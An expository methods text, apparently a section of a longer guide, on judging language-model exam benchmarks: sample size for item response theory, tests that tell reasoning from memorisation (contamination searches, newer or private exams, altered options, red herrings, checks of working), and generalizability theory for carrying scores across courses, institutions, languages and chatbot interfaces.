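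The shortage of test-takers is probably the most serious difficulty. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) cites a classic guideline of about 500 examinees for a stable two-parameter fit, or 50 to 100 under favourable conditions. Few exam benchmarks have results from that many models, and many models are variants of each other, so they add less information than the same number of unrelated models would. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) split 192 models into halves. On two safety tests, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% to 38% of that discrimination in the other. Statistical priors, which pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values, raised this to between 68% and 76%. With that correction, about ten adaptively chosen items recovered the full score on several tests.

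Item values fitted to one language or one set of models can also fail to apply to another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted the formula separately to each language version of MGSM and found an average correlation of only 0.10 between the discrimination values, so a translated exam needs its own fit. Hofmann and colleagues note that items no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot rank newer models above that level until someone refits it.

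Researchers disagree about whether the method is worth the effort. Madaan and colleagues criticised it in 2024 for making scores less stable, and Wang doubts that a few items can give a reliable signal when answers vary a lot between runs. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed the instability for fixed short tests. Scores on one such test of 100 items fluctuated more during training than scores on 100 random items (30.5 against 19.8 on their measure), but adaptive selection reduced this to 6.1. The result supports using adaptive selection to track a model through training on well-studied tests, but it is weaker evidence for using it on a new exam with a few finished models.

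A university that runs ten models on a new 200-item exam would have 2,000 marks, far too few to estimate the 400 item values and ten abilities in the two-parameter formula. It should report the ordinary score with its standard error and release the marks, so that someone can estimate the item values once enough models have taken the exam.

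## Testing whether correct answers come from reasoning or memory

A model that had memorised the answer key would get nearly every question right on every run, so its score and standard error could not show whether it had reasoned or remembered. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model reasons needs other tests, and a definition of reasoning that those tests can check.

A workable definition of reasoning is deriving an answer through steps that still work when the problem's surface details change, such as names, numbers, wording and irrelevant information. The table uses the coin question to show what to expect from three ways of reaching an answer when the problem is altered.

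| How the model gets its answer | Two heads in three tosses | Two heads in seven tosses | Two heads in seven tosses, but not in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the item | 3/8 (right) | 3/8 or a guess | 3/8 or a guess |
| Recall of a solution pattern | 3/8 (right) | 21/128 (right) | 21/128 (wrong) |
| Derivation | 3/8 (right) | 21/128 (right) | 15/128 (right) |

A model that recalls a solution pattern applies the usual method for a familiar type of question. Here, it counts the 21 ways to place two heads among seven tosses and divides by the 128 possible sequences. The last version looks almost the same, but the ban on consecutive heads leaves only 15 ways, so the usual method gives the wrong answer.

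Recalling patterns is a legitimate way to answer exam questions. A student who recognizes a standard problem and applies the right formula has learned much of what a course teaches, and will probably do well on next year's exam too. But a score earned this way is weak evidence that the student can solve problems that depart from the standard type.

The same question can also test different things in different models. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) gives the example of school mathematics problems. A model trained on three of them may have to reason through a fourth, while one trained on 10,000 may only need to continue a familiar pattern. The paper's definition of reasoning is narrower than the one above, requiring a search in which the solver uses the results so far to choose each step and decide when to stop.

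### Searching for the questions

The most direct check is to look for the test questions where a model could have seen them. Anyone can search the web for a question's wording, and *BenchMarker* found 45% of its MMLU sample this way. A match shows that the model could have trained on the question, but not that it did or that it remembers the answer.

People with access to the training data can run an overlap search, which flags test questions that share a long run of text with a training document. OpenAI's search for GPT-4 looked for matching strings of 50 characters. Outsiders can run this search only for the few models whose developers publish their data, and it will usually miss a reworded copy of a question.

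In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for passages that set the same task as a test item in different words or supplied the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one such passage for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a set from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the matches.

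Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model hadn't trained on, but stayed flat on a related test of detective puzzles. This looks like recall of a solution pattern specific to MuSR's kind of question. The detective puzzles are a weak control, though, because Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on them. Scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 or 11 points when reworded questions made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data.

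Evaluators who don't have the training data can test a model's memory by giving it the start of a question and asking it to continue. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) did this with the first 40% of each riddle in a well-known set. All nine models completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost word for word. The models that completed more riddles also solved more of them (rank correlation of 0.88), which the paper interprets as a sign of retrieval. But the correlation is based on only nine models, and it could also mean that stronger models both remember more and reason better. The test also misses questions that the model saw in reworded form, and a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

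A model that has seen a benchmark's questions in training doesn't necessarily score suspiciously high, so a low score doesn't prove that the questions were new to it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) put six whole benchmarks into a small model's training data three times over. The model's average score rose from 42% to 53%, and its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 22% to only 40%.

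### Using questions newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 81% of easy Codeforces problems released up to September 2021, when its training data ended, and 12% of those released afterwards.

Recent results on exams are less dramatic. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) found that models scored no lower on newer questions from Taiwanese legal exams. GPT-4o, for example, scored 65.7% on the 2020 questions and 66.1% on those from 2024. This comparison is a useful test for memorization only if a model's training ended before the latest exams and the exams stayed equally hard.

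*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compared models' scores on Vietnam's 2025 national exams, which had been public for over a year, with their scores on the 2026 exams, using students' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Across ten subjects, the estimated advantage on the older exams was positive but too small to distinguish from zero. The study rightly treats this as a null result and not as proof that the models hadn't seen the 2025 papers.

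On other material, some models still score much lower on new items than on familiar ones. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) compared well-known Chinese riddles called *xiehouyu* with newly written ones. Leading Chinese models scored up to 38.6 points lower on the new riddles, while the gap for mainly English-language models was under 10 points. Greater exposure to Chinese text would explain why the Chinese models' scores fell so much more. The new riddles may also be harder, but that alone wouldn't explain the difference between the two groups.

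The test depends on the questions being newer than the model's training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, which usually refers to pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. Later questions can still enter during post-training, the shorter stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its result, since the physics olympiad took place in July 2025, after Gemini 3.1 Pro's January 2025 cutoff but before the model's release in February 2026.

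The release date is therefore the safer limit. Stated cutoffs are getting close to release dates. *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists cutoffs of June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. It also notes that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work, so an old exam can't replace a new one.

The cleanest test is to run the models as soon as the exam comes out, with web search switched off, as *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) did. But lecturers reuse questions, so a model may still recall some answers. Even if the questions are new, most may be of old types, which a model could solve by recalling a pattern.

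### Private exams and UNED-ACCESS 2024

A benchmark builder who can't wait for a new exam can use private questions instead. UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, runs an entrance course for people over 25 and doesn't normally publish the answers to its exams. In *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams*, Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues (2024) collected 1,003 multiple-choice questions in 11 subjects from these exams, held between 2009 and 2022. Professional translators put the questions into English.

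The team ran 12 models on this set, called UNED-ACCESS 2024, and on 2,822 MMLU questions of similar level and subject. They corrected the scores for guessing, so that 0 means chance performance and 1 means a perfect score, and gave each subject equal weight.

| Model | UNED-ACCESS 2024 (private) | MMLU subset (public) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
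| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The 12 models' scores on MMLU and the private exams had a correlation of 0.98, and the two rankings differed only by swaps between neighbouring models. On average, the models did slightly better on the private exams (0.55) than on MMLU (0.50). They would be expected to do worse on the private exams if they had relied heavily on memorised MMLU answers.

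This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it looks. The private questions may be easier, which could hide a benefit from having seen the public ones. The correlation doesn't rule out contamination either, because it would be the same if contamination had added 0.10 to every model's MMLU score.

The exams may not be completely private, either. Sánchez Salido and colleagues searched the web and found a few scanned exams, mostly from coaching schools, with the right answers marked in pen. They also suspect that recurring questions could have reached the models in other forms. Testing a commercial model also means sending the questions to the company that runs it, so the account's terms should rule out training on them.

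The results by subject are more suggestive. Even Claude 3 Opus, the best model, failed advanced mathematics, though it did well in biology and psychology. But it was a 2024 model answering with a single letter, and current models score much higher in mathematics.

### Changing the options, the numbers or the wording

Altering a question can reveal whether a model relies on memory, even when the original is public. In *None of the Others* (2025), Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco of the UNED team replaced the right option in each multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers". A model that remembers the original answer won't find it in the list, and has to reject every other option to answer correctly. These are the results in English for four of the models.

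| Model | MMLU | MMLU, altered | UNED | UNED, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |

Replacing the correct option with "none of the others" reduced models' accuracy by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exams. The size of these losses doesn't measure memorisation, because the altered questions are also harder. Rejecting three wrong options takes more knowledge than recognising the right one, and models may have learned that "none of the others" is rarely correct.

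The larger loss on the public test is better evidence, since the extra difficulty applies to both. But MMLU also has an unusually large share of faulty questions. If an item has two right options and the substitution removes one, the answer key becomes wrong. Such problems can be common. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that a clinician's check of 100 altered medical exam questions left only 68 for the test. The automatic filter for the UNED exams kept 950 of 1,003. The substitution is riskier for medical questions, which often ask for the best treatment, but faulty items probably still cause some of the losses on MMLU.

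Percentage losses can also mislead when models have different scores on the original questions. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the smallest loss on MMLU, which Sánchez Salido and colleagues take as a sign of better reasoning, but o3-mini answered more of the altered questions correctly. An evaluator should report the score on the altered questions as well as the drop.

Changing the numbers works for questions without answer options, and it makes a model that repeats the original answer easy to spot. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), models that had to answer without writing out their working gave the original answer to about 30% of the changed questions. The share fell when they could write out new working, to below 20% in most languages for the largest model. The same model can therefore look more or less reliant on memory depending on whether it can write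 out its working.

A model that gives the original answer to an altered question isn't always remembering that question. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which altered puzzles from a linguistics olympiad, points out that the model might instead be following a pattern common in the languages it knows best. Correct answers to questions with changed numbers are just as ambiguous, because a model that remembers the right formula can apply it to any numbers.

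More drastic changes to the text test reading as well as reasoning. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to AIME problems, including distorted syntax and unusual visual layouts. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%. Some open models fell to 0% on the most distorted versions. All the models did fairly well when only the words changed, so a large average loss probably reflects trouble with unusual formats more than memorised answers.

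### The 25-question statics study

A study using problems from statics, the mechanics of balanced forces, shows how easily changes to test problems can get mixed up. In *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability*, Culleton and Chang (2026) had ChatGPT write statics problems until it began to repeat itself, and kept 25. They then redrew these as diagrams, and finally changed the numbers in the diagrams.

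| Type of question | Number | Text | Diagram | Diagram, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Direct calculation | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Multi-step | 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 25 | 25 (100%) | 17 (68%) | 15 (60%) |

ChatGPT's 100% score was nearly guaranteed, because the study was designed to collect questions that ChatGPT could answer. Gemini scored 60% on the same text.

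The drop to 68% shows that diagrams made the problems harder for ChatGPT. Culleton and Chang attribute this to multi-step reasoning, because the model usually followed a suitable procedure and got the numbers wrong. But misreading a length or an angle from the diagram would produce the same kind of error, and the study didn't separately test whether the model read the values correctly.

With new numbers, the model missed only two more questions. Its score fell by two on conceptual questions and by two on calculation questions but rose by two on multi-step ones, so at least six results changed. The paired formula for comparing scores gives a *z* of at most 2/√6, or about 0.8, which is well within chance. If the model had been recalling stored answers to the multi-step problems, its score on them should have fallen instead of rising.

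There was no text-only version with new numbers. It would have shown whether ChatGPT could still solve its own problems when neither the diagram nor memorized values could affect the result.

### Adding irrelevant information

An evaluator can also leave the question intact and add an irrelevant passage. Early work did this with school arithmetic, and by 2024 researchers had reported that a single irrelevant clause could lower scores by up to 65%. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) extended the method to university exams with the Graduate Economic Reasoning Benchmark (GERB), a set of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems.

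Each problem has one verified answer and a full worked solution, and Akimitsu keeps both the problems and the solutions private. A typical problem is 226 words long. The red herring is an added passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Each problem appears with and without the red herring, and each of those versions appears with and without a request for a complete explanation. Thirty-eight models answered all four forms of every problem five times, giving 45,402 scored answers.

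| | No red herring | Red herring |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% |
| Explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% |

Accuracy on the clean problems was 58.7%, ranging from 27.4% for the weakest model to 83.4% for the strongest. Adding the red herring passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points overall, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 18 points. The interval is wide despite the 45,402 answers because there are only 60 problems. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the passage, and the exception barely changed. Asking for an explanation raised scores by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce the passage's effect.

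The models ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The tested models ran without tools and in their default modes, so the Claude models did not use extended reasoning. Akimitsu requested a temperature of zero, but some reasoning models ignore that setting.

Models that reason by default fell from 66.5% to 55.1%, and models with no reasoning mode fell from 44.3% to 30.4%. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because the losses in points are too similar to tell apart. As a share of the clean score, however, the losses are 17% and 31%. Only five models had no reasoning mode, so this difference isn't firm evidence that reasoning protects, but Akimitsu's conclusion is still too strong.

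It is harder to decide whether distraction shows a lack of reasoning. A solver who works from the structure of the problem should see that the passage is irrelevant, which suggests that it does. When the models were asked to explain their answers, the share with correct reasoning fell by 12 points, almost as much as accuracy. But the final answers still followed from the working about as often as before, so the models were mostly reasoning coherently while deriving the wrong thing.

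A model that gets a question wrong after irrelevant information is added may still have reasoned coherently from a misreading of the problem. Exam questions rarely contain useless information, so a solver has some reason to assume that every sentence matters. Getting the question right isn't proof of reasoning either, because a model that had memorised the answer might ignore the added information and still be correct.

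Akimitsu argues that comparing two versions of the same problem cancels out whatever the model remembers about it. This is a good reason to attribute the 12.3-point difference to the passage, but it also means the difference can't be used to tell how much of the 58.7% came from memory. Keeping the problems private helps limit memorization, though some of the underlying qualifying-exam questions may be known.

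The GERB study had no human group, so it doesn't show whether the models are unusually easy to distract. Economics students might lose 2 points or 20 to the same passages. A version with obviously irrelevant padding of the same length would separate the effect of a misleading passage from that of a longer question. GERB is good evidence that a clean exam score overstates how well models do on problems with misleading detail, but not that the clean score came from recall.

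### Checking the steps

All the tests so far rely on the final answer to show how the model reached it. The alternative is to examine the working, and Nwadike and colleagues distinguish between valid and faithful working. Working is valid if each step is correct and the steps fit together. It is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. A model could recall the answer 3/8 and then write a valid but unfaithful derivation.

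To test faithfulness, an evaluator changes a step in the model's working and lets the model continue. In the coin question, the evaluator might change the number of sequences with exactly two heads from three to four and see whether the answer becomes 4/8. If the answer stays at 3/8, the written steps may not have produced it. But a model that corrected the error would also answer 3/8, so someone has to read the continuation. Some companies also hide most of their models' working. In Akimitsu's pilot, GPT-5.5 often returned a bare answer after hundreds of hidden tokens, even when prompted to explain.

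Step-by-step checks can also locate failures. *Classroom Final Exam* broke each instructor's solution into a chain of small questions with answers, then used the chains to study the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had got wrong. Given the correct earlier steps, the model usually answered the next question with 80% to 90% accuracy. The chains for the unsolved text problems averaged about 11 steps, and a model with an independent 85% chance of success on each step would complete all 11 only about 17% of the time (0.85¹¹). This suggests that single steps are a major obstacle in long solutions, although the study concludes that single steps aren't the main obstacle overall.

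In another experiment, the model attempted the whole problem with different kinds of help. One correct intermediate result, given with its question, helped nearly as much as a long list of the small questions without answers. In the block-and-puck problem, such a result might be that the product of the puck's distance from the wall at each collision and the relative speed just afterwards stays constant. A solver who knows this can finish with conservation of energy. A solver given only a list of questions, such as "find the speeds after the first collision", still has to do the difficult part.

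This suggests that the model could often identify roughly what to work out but couldn't get the intermediate values right. The experiment covers only one model, and a result from late in a solution may reveal most of the answer. It also explains only wrong answers. Because the problems came from public course pages, the model could still have recalled some of the right answers from memory.

### What would justify a reasoning score

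No single test above can support the claim, but their blind spots differ, so a combination can. For the statistics course, it could look like this:

1. Write 100 new items after the release of every model in the comparison, keep them private and switch off web search. This makes recall of the item very unlikely.
2. Write two variants of each item. One has new numbers. The other looks similar but has a different structure, like the ban on consecutive heads, so that the usual method gives a known wrong answer. A second expert solves every version.
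3. Give the versions to different groups of students as well as to the models, to find out how much harder the variants are for people.
4. Ask the models for their working and mark its validity on a sample of right answers. Where the working is visible, change a step in some of them and read what follows.
5. Add irrelevant passages only if the claim covers messy problems, with a padded version for comparison and the same student groups.

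The variant with a new structure matters most. Suppose a model scores 75% on the original items, 74% with new numbers and 60% with a new structure, while students score 62%, 61% and 49%. The model loses 15 points on the new structure and the students lose 13, so it handles the change about as well as they do. If the model scored 35% on the new structure, it would lose 40 points, and its original 75% would mostly measure its ability to apply familiar methods. With 100 items, the chance error in the model's loss is about 5 points, so a difference of a few points between the model's loss and the students' could be due to chance.

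If a model passes the first kind of comparison and its correct answers mostly rest on valid working, its score can be called a reasoning score for this type of problem. That score should be the share of items on which the model got the original and both variants right, because a right answer to the original alone could be a recalled pattern. If the builder can produce only new private items, the score just measures how often the model solves unseen questions from this course.

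## Judging whether a result holds for other courses and institutions

A model that solves most of the new, private questions from a statistics course will probably solve most of next year's too. It may still do badly in physics, or in statistics at another university, and testing it on more questions from the same course won't show whether it will. That requires results from the new setting, or from enough similar settings to show how much scores usually vary between them.

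The table separates four kinds of change.

| New setting | What usually stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Another year's paper | Syllabus, notation, marking norms | The questions, the examiner, how long the paper has been online |
| Another course at the same institution | Language, general marking rules | Syllabus, notation, question style |
| Another institution | The subject | Depth of the syllabus, notation, marking norms, question style, whether past papers are public |
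| Another language or way of using the model | The content of the questions | Wording, the amount of training text in that language, hidden instructions, tools |

A model can lose marks because of small differences between courses. Some courses count 0 as a natural number and others start at 1, so a proof that begins at 1 can be complete at one university and incomplete at another. If only one of two universities posts its old papers with solutions online, a model may also do worse on the other's unpublished papers because it can't have memorised them, even if both courses are equally hard.

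### How generalizability theory splits the variation

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as items, courses, institutions and graders. Brennan (1992) explains it in *Generalizability Theory* with an invented writing test in which every student answers the same essay questions and the same raters mark all the essays.

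| Source of variation | Variance for one essay and one rater |
|---|---|
| Some students write better than others | 0.25 |
| Some questions are harder | 0.06 |
| Some raters are stricter | 0.02 |
| Students differ in which questions suit them | 0.15 |
| Raters differ in which students they favour | 0.04 |
| Raters differ in which questions they mark strictly | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

The first row is what the test is meant to measure, and the others are error. To find the error in an average over three questions and two raters, the evaluator divides each variance by the number of questions, the number of raters, or both:

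0.06/3 + 0.02/2 + 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.12

The standard error is the square root of the error variance, about 0.35. It falls to 0.30 if the scores are used only to rank students, because hard questions and strict raters affect every student equally and those two terms drop out.

For an exam-based benchmark, models take the place of students, and courses and institutions become further sources of error. In simplified form, the error in one model's average score is

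error variance = V(institutions)/*n* of institutions + V(courses)/*n* of courses + V(items)/*n* of items + V(graders)/*n* of graders

Each term shrinks only when its own *n* grows. A test with 200 items from one course has very little item error, but its course and institution terms are as large as they can be.

Anand (2026) measured this effect for model graders in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat prompts, two graders marking 30 prompts separated the models as reliably as one grader marking 77. With a single grader, reliability could not reach 0.8 on Anand's scale, where 1 is perfect, however many prompts were used. This limit almost disappeared when graders chose the better of two answers instead of giving each a mark, so it depends on the marking method.

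A test's reliability also depends on the claim it is used to support. If Brennan's investigator wants to know only how students do on these three essay questions, differences between questions no longer count as error, and the reliability coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88. The test hasn't improved, and the higher coefficient applies only to these three questions. Similarly, a benchmark can be highly reliable for one statistics course even if its scores are little evidence of how a model would do in another.

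Estimating these variances requires data from many settings. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated them for five models on four safety benchmarks, running each model inside four different support programs. The reliability coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so reliability could be very low or high. About 59% of the variance came from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others, but this estimate is also rough because the study covered so few models and benchmarks.

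### From one course to a new one

Suppose a model's scores in different courses vary around its overall average with a standard deviation of 12 points, and each course's test is long enough to make item error negligible. The model scores 75% in one course. Both this course and the next one could be unusually easy or hard for the model, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(12² + 12²), or about 17 points. The 95% range for a new course is therefore 75% plus or minus 33 points, or 42% to 108%. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the normal distribution used to calculate this range is only an approximation.

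With *k* courses, the range for a new course is

±1.96 × √(12² + 12²/*k*)

| Courses tested | Range for the average | Range for a new course | The same, if these courses also have to supply the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±24 | ±33 | No estimate possible |
| 5 | ±11 | ±26 | ±42 |
| 10 | ±7 | ±25 | ±29 |
| 50 | ±3 | ±24 | ±24 |

Fifty courses are enough to estimate the average to within about 3 points, but they barely narrow the range for a new course, because the courses themselves differ. The last column uses a formula from *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* for predicting a new study's result from earlier ones. The formula replaces 1.96 with a larger number when there are few courses (3.18 for five), because a standard deviation estimated from so few is itself uncertain.

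*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* criticises the habit of reporting only an average and its confidence interval. It also advises caution with predicted ranges for new cases, even when the method used to calculate them is right about 95% of the time on average.

The evaluator can narrow the range by explaining why scores differ between courses. If a course's subject and its share of questions with figures accounted for half the variance between courses, the remaining standard deviation would be 8.5 points and the range for a new course would fall to about ±17 points.

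All of this assumes that the new course comes from the same population as the ones tested. Suppose universities also differ, with a standard deviation of 8 points on top of the differences between courses. The evaluator can choose 50 courses in several ways.

| Where the 50 courses come from | Range for the average across universities | Range for a course at a new university |
|---|---|---|
| One university | ±16 | ±32 |
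| Five universities, ten courses each | ±8 | ±29 |
| Ten universities, five courses each | ±6 | ±29 |

An evaluator with 50 courses from one university would not know about the 8 points. They would calculate ±3 and ±24, when the true figures for other universities are ±16 and ±32. They could not detect the mistake from the data, because measuring the spread between institutions requires data from more than one. EPFL's data have this limitation, since GPT-4's pass rates of 80% to 100% across programmes all come from one institution.

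### Eight mathematics exams at a UK university

The best recent data on differences between courses come from Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating undergraduate mathematics examinations in the era of generative AI*. They examined whether closed-book mathematics exams would still be useful if students sat them unsupervised with access to AI. They used all eight exams from the core first-year modules at a UK university in 2024–25, which had 33 questions in total.

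In March 2025, the team sent each question to the model ChatGPT then used, with an instruction to answer like a UK mathematics student. They kept five complete answers per question and copied them by hand into 40 exam scripts. The markers graded these scripts along with the students' and, as far as the team knows, were unaware that any came from a model. The team compared the results with those of the 128 students who sat all eight exams.

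| Module | ChatGPT's average | Students' average |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariable Calculus | 86.2 | 63.7 |
| Real Analysis | 81.4 | 67.2 |
| Calculus and Probability | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Applied Mathematics | 74.2 | 69.4 |
| Mechanics and Dynamics | 71.6 | 65.5 |
| Groups and Matrices | 63.6 | 70.6 |
| Logic and Linear Algebra | 61.4 | 74.0 |
| Integration | 53.8 | 66.8 |
| All eight | 71.1 | 69.1 |

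ChatGPT's averages on the eight modules have a standard deviation of 10.9 points, close to the 12 in the invented case. Walker and colleagues describe ChatGPT as remarkably consistent across the curriculum, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points compared with 15.1 for the students. But the 1.5 measures how much ChatGPT's eight-exam average would change if it answered the same papers again, not how much its results vary between courses.

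Applying the formula for a new course to these eight averages gives a range of 71 plus or minus 28 for a ninth module of the same kind. Each paper has only four or five questions, so some of the spread of 10.9 comes from the choice of questions rather than from differences between modules. The result of a ninth exam of the same length would also depend on the choice of questions, so the range is still a fair guide to it.

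Two of the modules show how local conditions affect a score. ChatGPT lost marks in Integration because it relied on results that students normally learn in the third year. A course that let students quote those results might have given the same answers many more marks. ChatGPT gained marks in Multivariable Calculus from a programming question, which it answered almost perfectly every time. A university that teaches programming separately would probably see a lower score on its calculus exam.

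Walker and colleagues expect the exams to be typical of UK mathematics degrees, which is plausible, but they tested no other university's exams. They present the results as a lower bound on what AI could do in such exams, since they gave ChatGPT no lecture notes and used a simple prompt. That is reasonable for the exams they tested, and newer models would very likely score higher. But other universities' exams could be harder for the model or have different marking rules, so the results don't set a lower bound for them.

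### The Tel Aviv data-structures exams

The Tel Aviv study covers many years of one course rather than one year of many courses. Besides GPT-4o, Gabay and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did slightly better, with 62% on the multiple-choice questions and 49% on the short ones. They also tested two small open models, which scored close to chance on the multiple-choice part.

The exam papers date from 2001 to 2018, but the study reports scores by topic and not by year, so readers cannot tell whether the results hold from one year to the next. If the syllabus, the examiners or the amount of material online changed over that period, the overall score would not show the effect. Splitting the existing results by year would take little extra work, although 200 questions from up to 57 papers would allow only a comparison of broad periods.

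The topic scores give a rough idea of how much a different syllabus could change a model's total. When it wasn't asked to work step by step, Claude scored 80% on arrays and linked lists but 34% on amortised analysis, which works out the average cost of an operation over a long sequence. If another university moved 20% of its marks from arrays and linked lists to amortised analysis, Claude's total would fall by about 9 points (0.20 × 46). This figure is rough because the two topics had only 22 and 14 questions.

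Gabay and colleagues argue that real exams from several years test models more authentically than questions written for a benchmark. They conclude that the models did well above chance on university-level data-structures questions but that students should still check the answers. They don't discuss whether other universities would see similar results, and their data can't show this because they cover a single course. The control-systems study at Illinois has the same limitation.

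The scores also apply only to English versions of the exams, which were translated from Hebrew. The models might do better or worse on the Hebrew originals.

### Similar rankings don't mean similar scores

The evidence that rankings carry over is better. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how 52 small models ranked on 37 benchmarks. Six were exam benchmarks in English or Chinese, including MMLU, and all six fell into one group. Rank correlations among the six were above 0.7, except those involving GAOKAO-bench, which uses questions from China's university entrance exam.

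Zan and colleagues suggest that running one benchmark from such a group is enough. That is a sensible way to save money when sorting weak small models from strong ones. But if scores follow a bell curve, two tests with a rank correlation of 0.7 put about one in four pairs of models in opposite orders. All 52 models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the result may not apply to the leading models.

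Agreement can be much closer than this, as with MMLU and UNED's Spanish entrance exams. Even there, Llama 2 7B scored far higher on the Spanish exams than on MMLU. Correlations don't measure such gaps, because if every model scored 20 points lower at a second university than at the first, the two sets of scores would still correlate perfectly.

Latent-factor models offer a possible reason for the similar rankings. They explain scores on many tests by a few hidden abilities, as psychologists do for people. If one ability lies behind most exam scores, a result in one course is evidence about the others. However, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the main "ability" often just reflects the size of the language model. Large language models beat small ones on nearly everything, so tests will correlate highly in any collection of mixed sizes. Those correlations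 are little help in choosing between two leading models of similar size.

The thesis proposes a model that treats a language model's size as a cause of its ability rather than as the same thing. The proposed model predicted scores on tasks outside the fitted data more accurately than methods based on size trends did, which is some evidence that abilities carry over between tasks. But the tasks came from a public leaderboard for language models, and nobody has yet shown that the same abilities predict marks across universities.

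Even a real lead can disappear in a particular course. Suppose model A beats model B by 5 points on average, each model's scores vary between courses by 12 points, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of

12 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 5.4 points

and B would come out ahead in about 18% of new courses. A department choosing a model for its own course should therefore test both on its own questions if their average scores are this close.

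### Changing the language or the way of using the model

Testing in a different language can change how models rank as well as lower their scores. In *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams*, Lothritz and Cabot (2025) gave 45 models 630 questions from official exams in Luxembourgish, which has about 600,000 speakers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% at the beginner level and 69% at the most advanced.

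The medium-sized models did worse than guessing and often worse than smaller ones. At the beginner level, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 57% and the 70-billion version scored 21%. Scores below chance usually point to a problem other than the language. The study counted replies that differed too much from the listed options as invalid, so the larger models may have answered in the wrong form. An evaluator who moves a test into another language should read a sample of the failed replies before drawing conclusions about the model.

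Lothritz and Cabot also found that exam scores could predict how well models wrote headlines and short descriptions in Luxembourgish. This is encouraging for using exams as a quick check of a model's ability in a language. But the models ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes a relationship easier to find, so exam scores may not help to choose among the best models.

How people access the model also matters. Most evaluators use an API, a connection that lets programs send questions to a model, while most people use a chatbot on a website or in an app. The chatbot adds hidden instructions and other software between the user and the model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, asking each question five times through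 the API and five times through the chatbot.

All seven systems scored lower on average through the chatbot than through the API, by 3.4 points overall. The rankings from the two routes had an average correlation of only 0.52. For example, on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but Haiku led by 89.0% to 88.3% through the chatbot.

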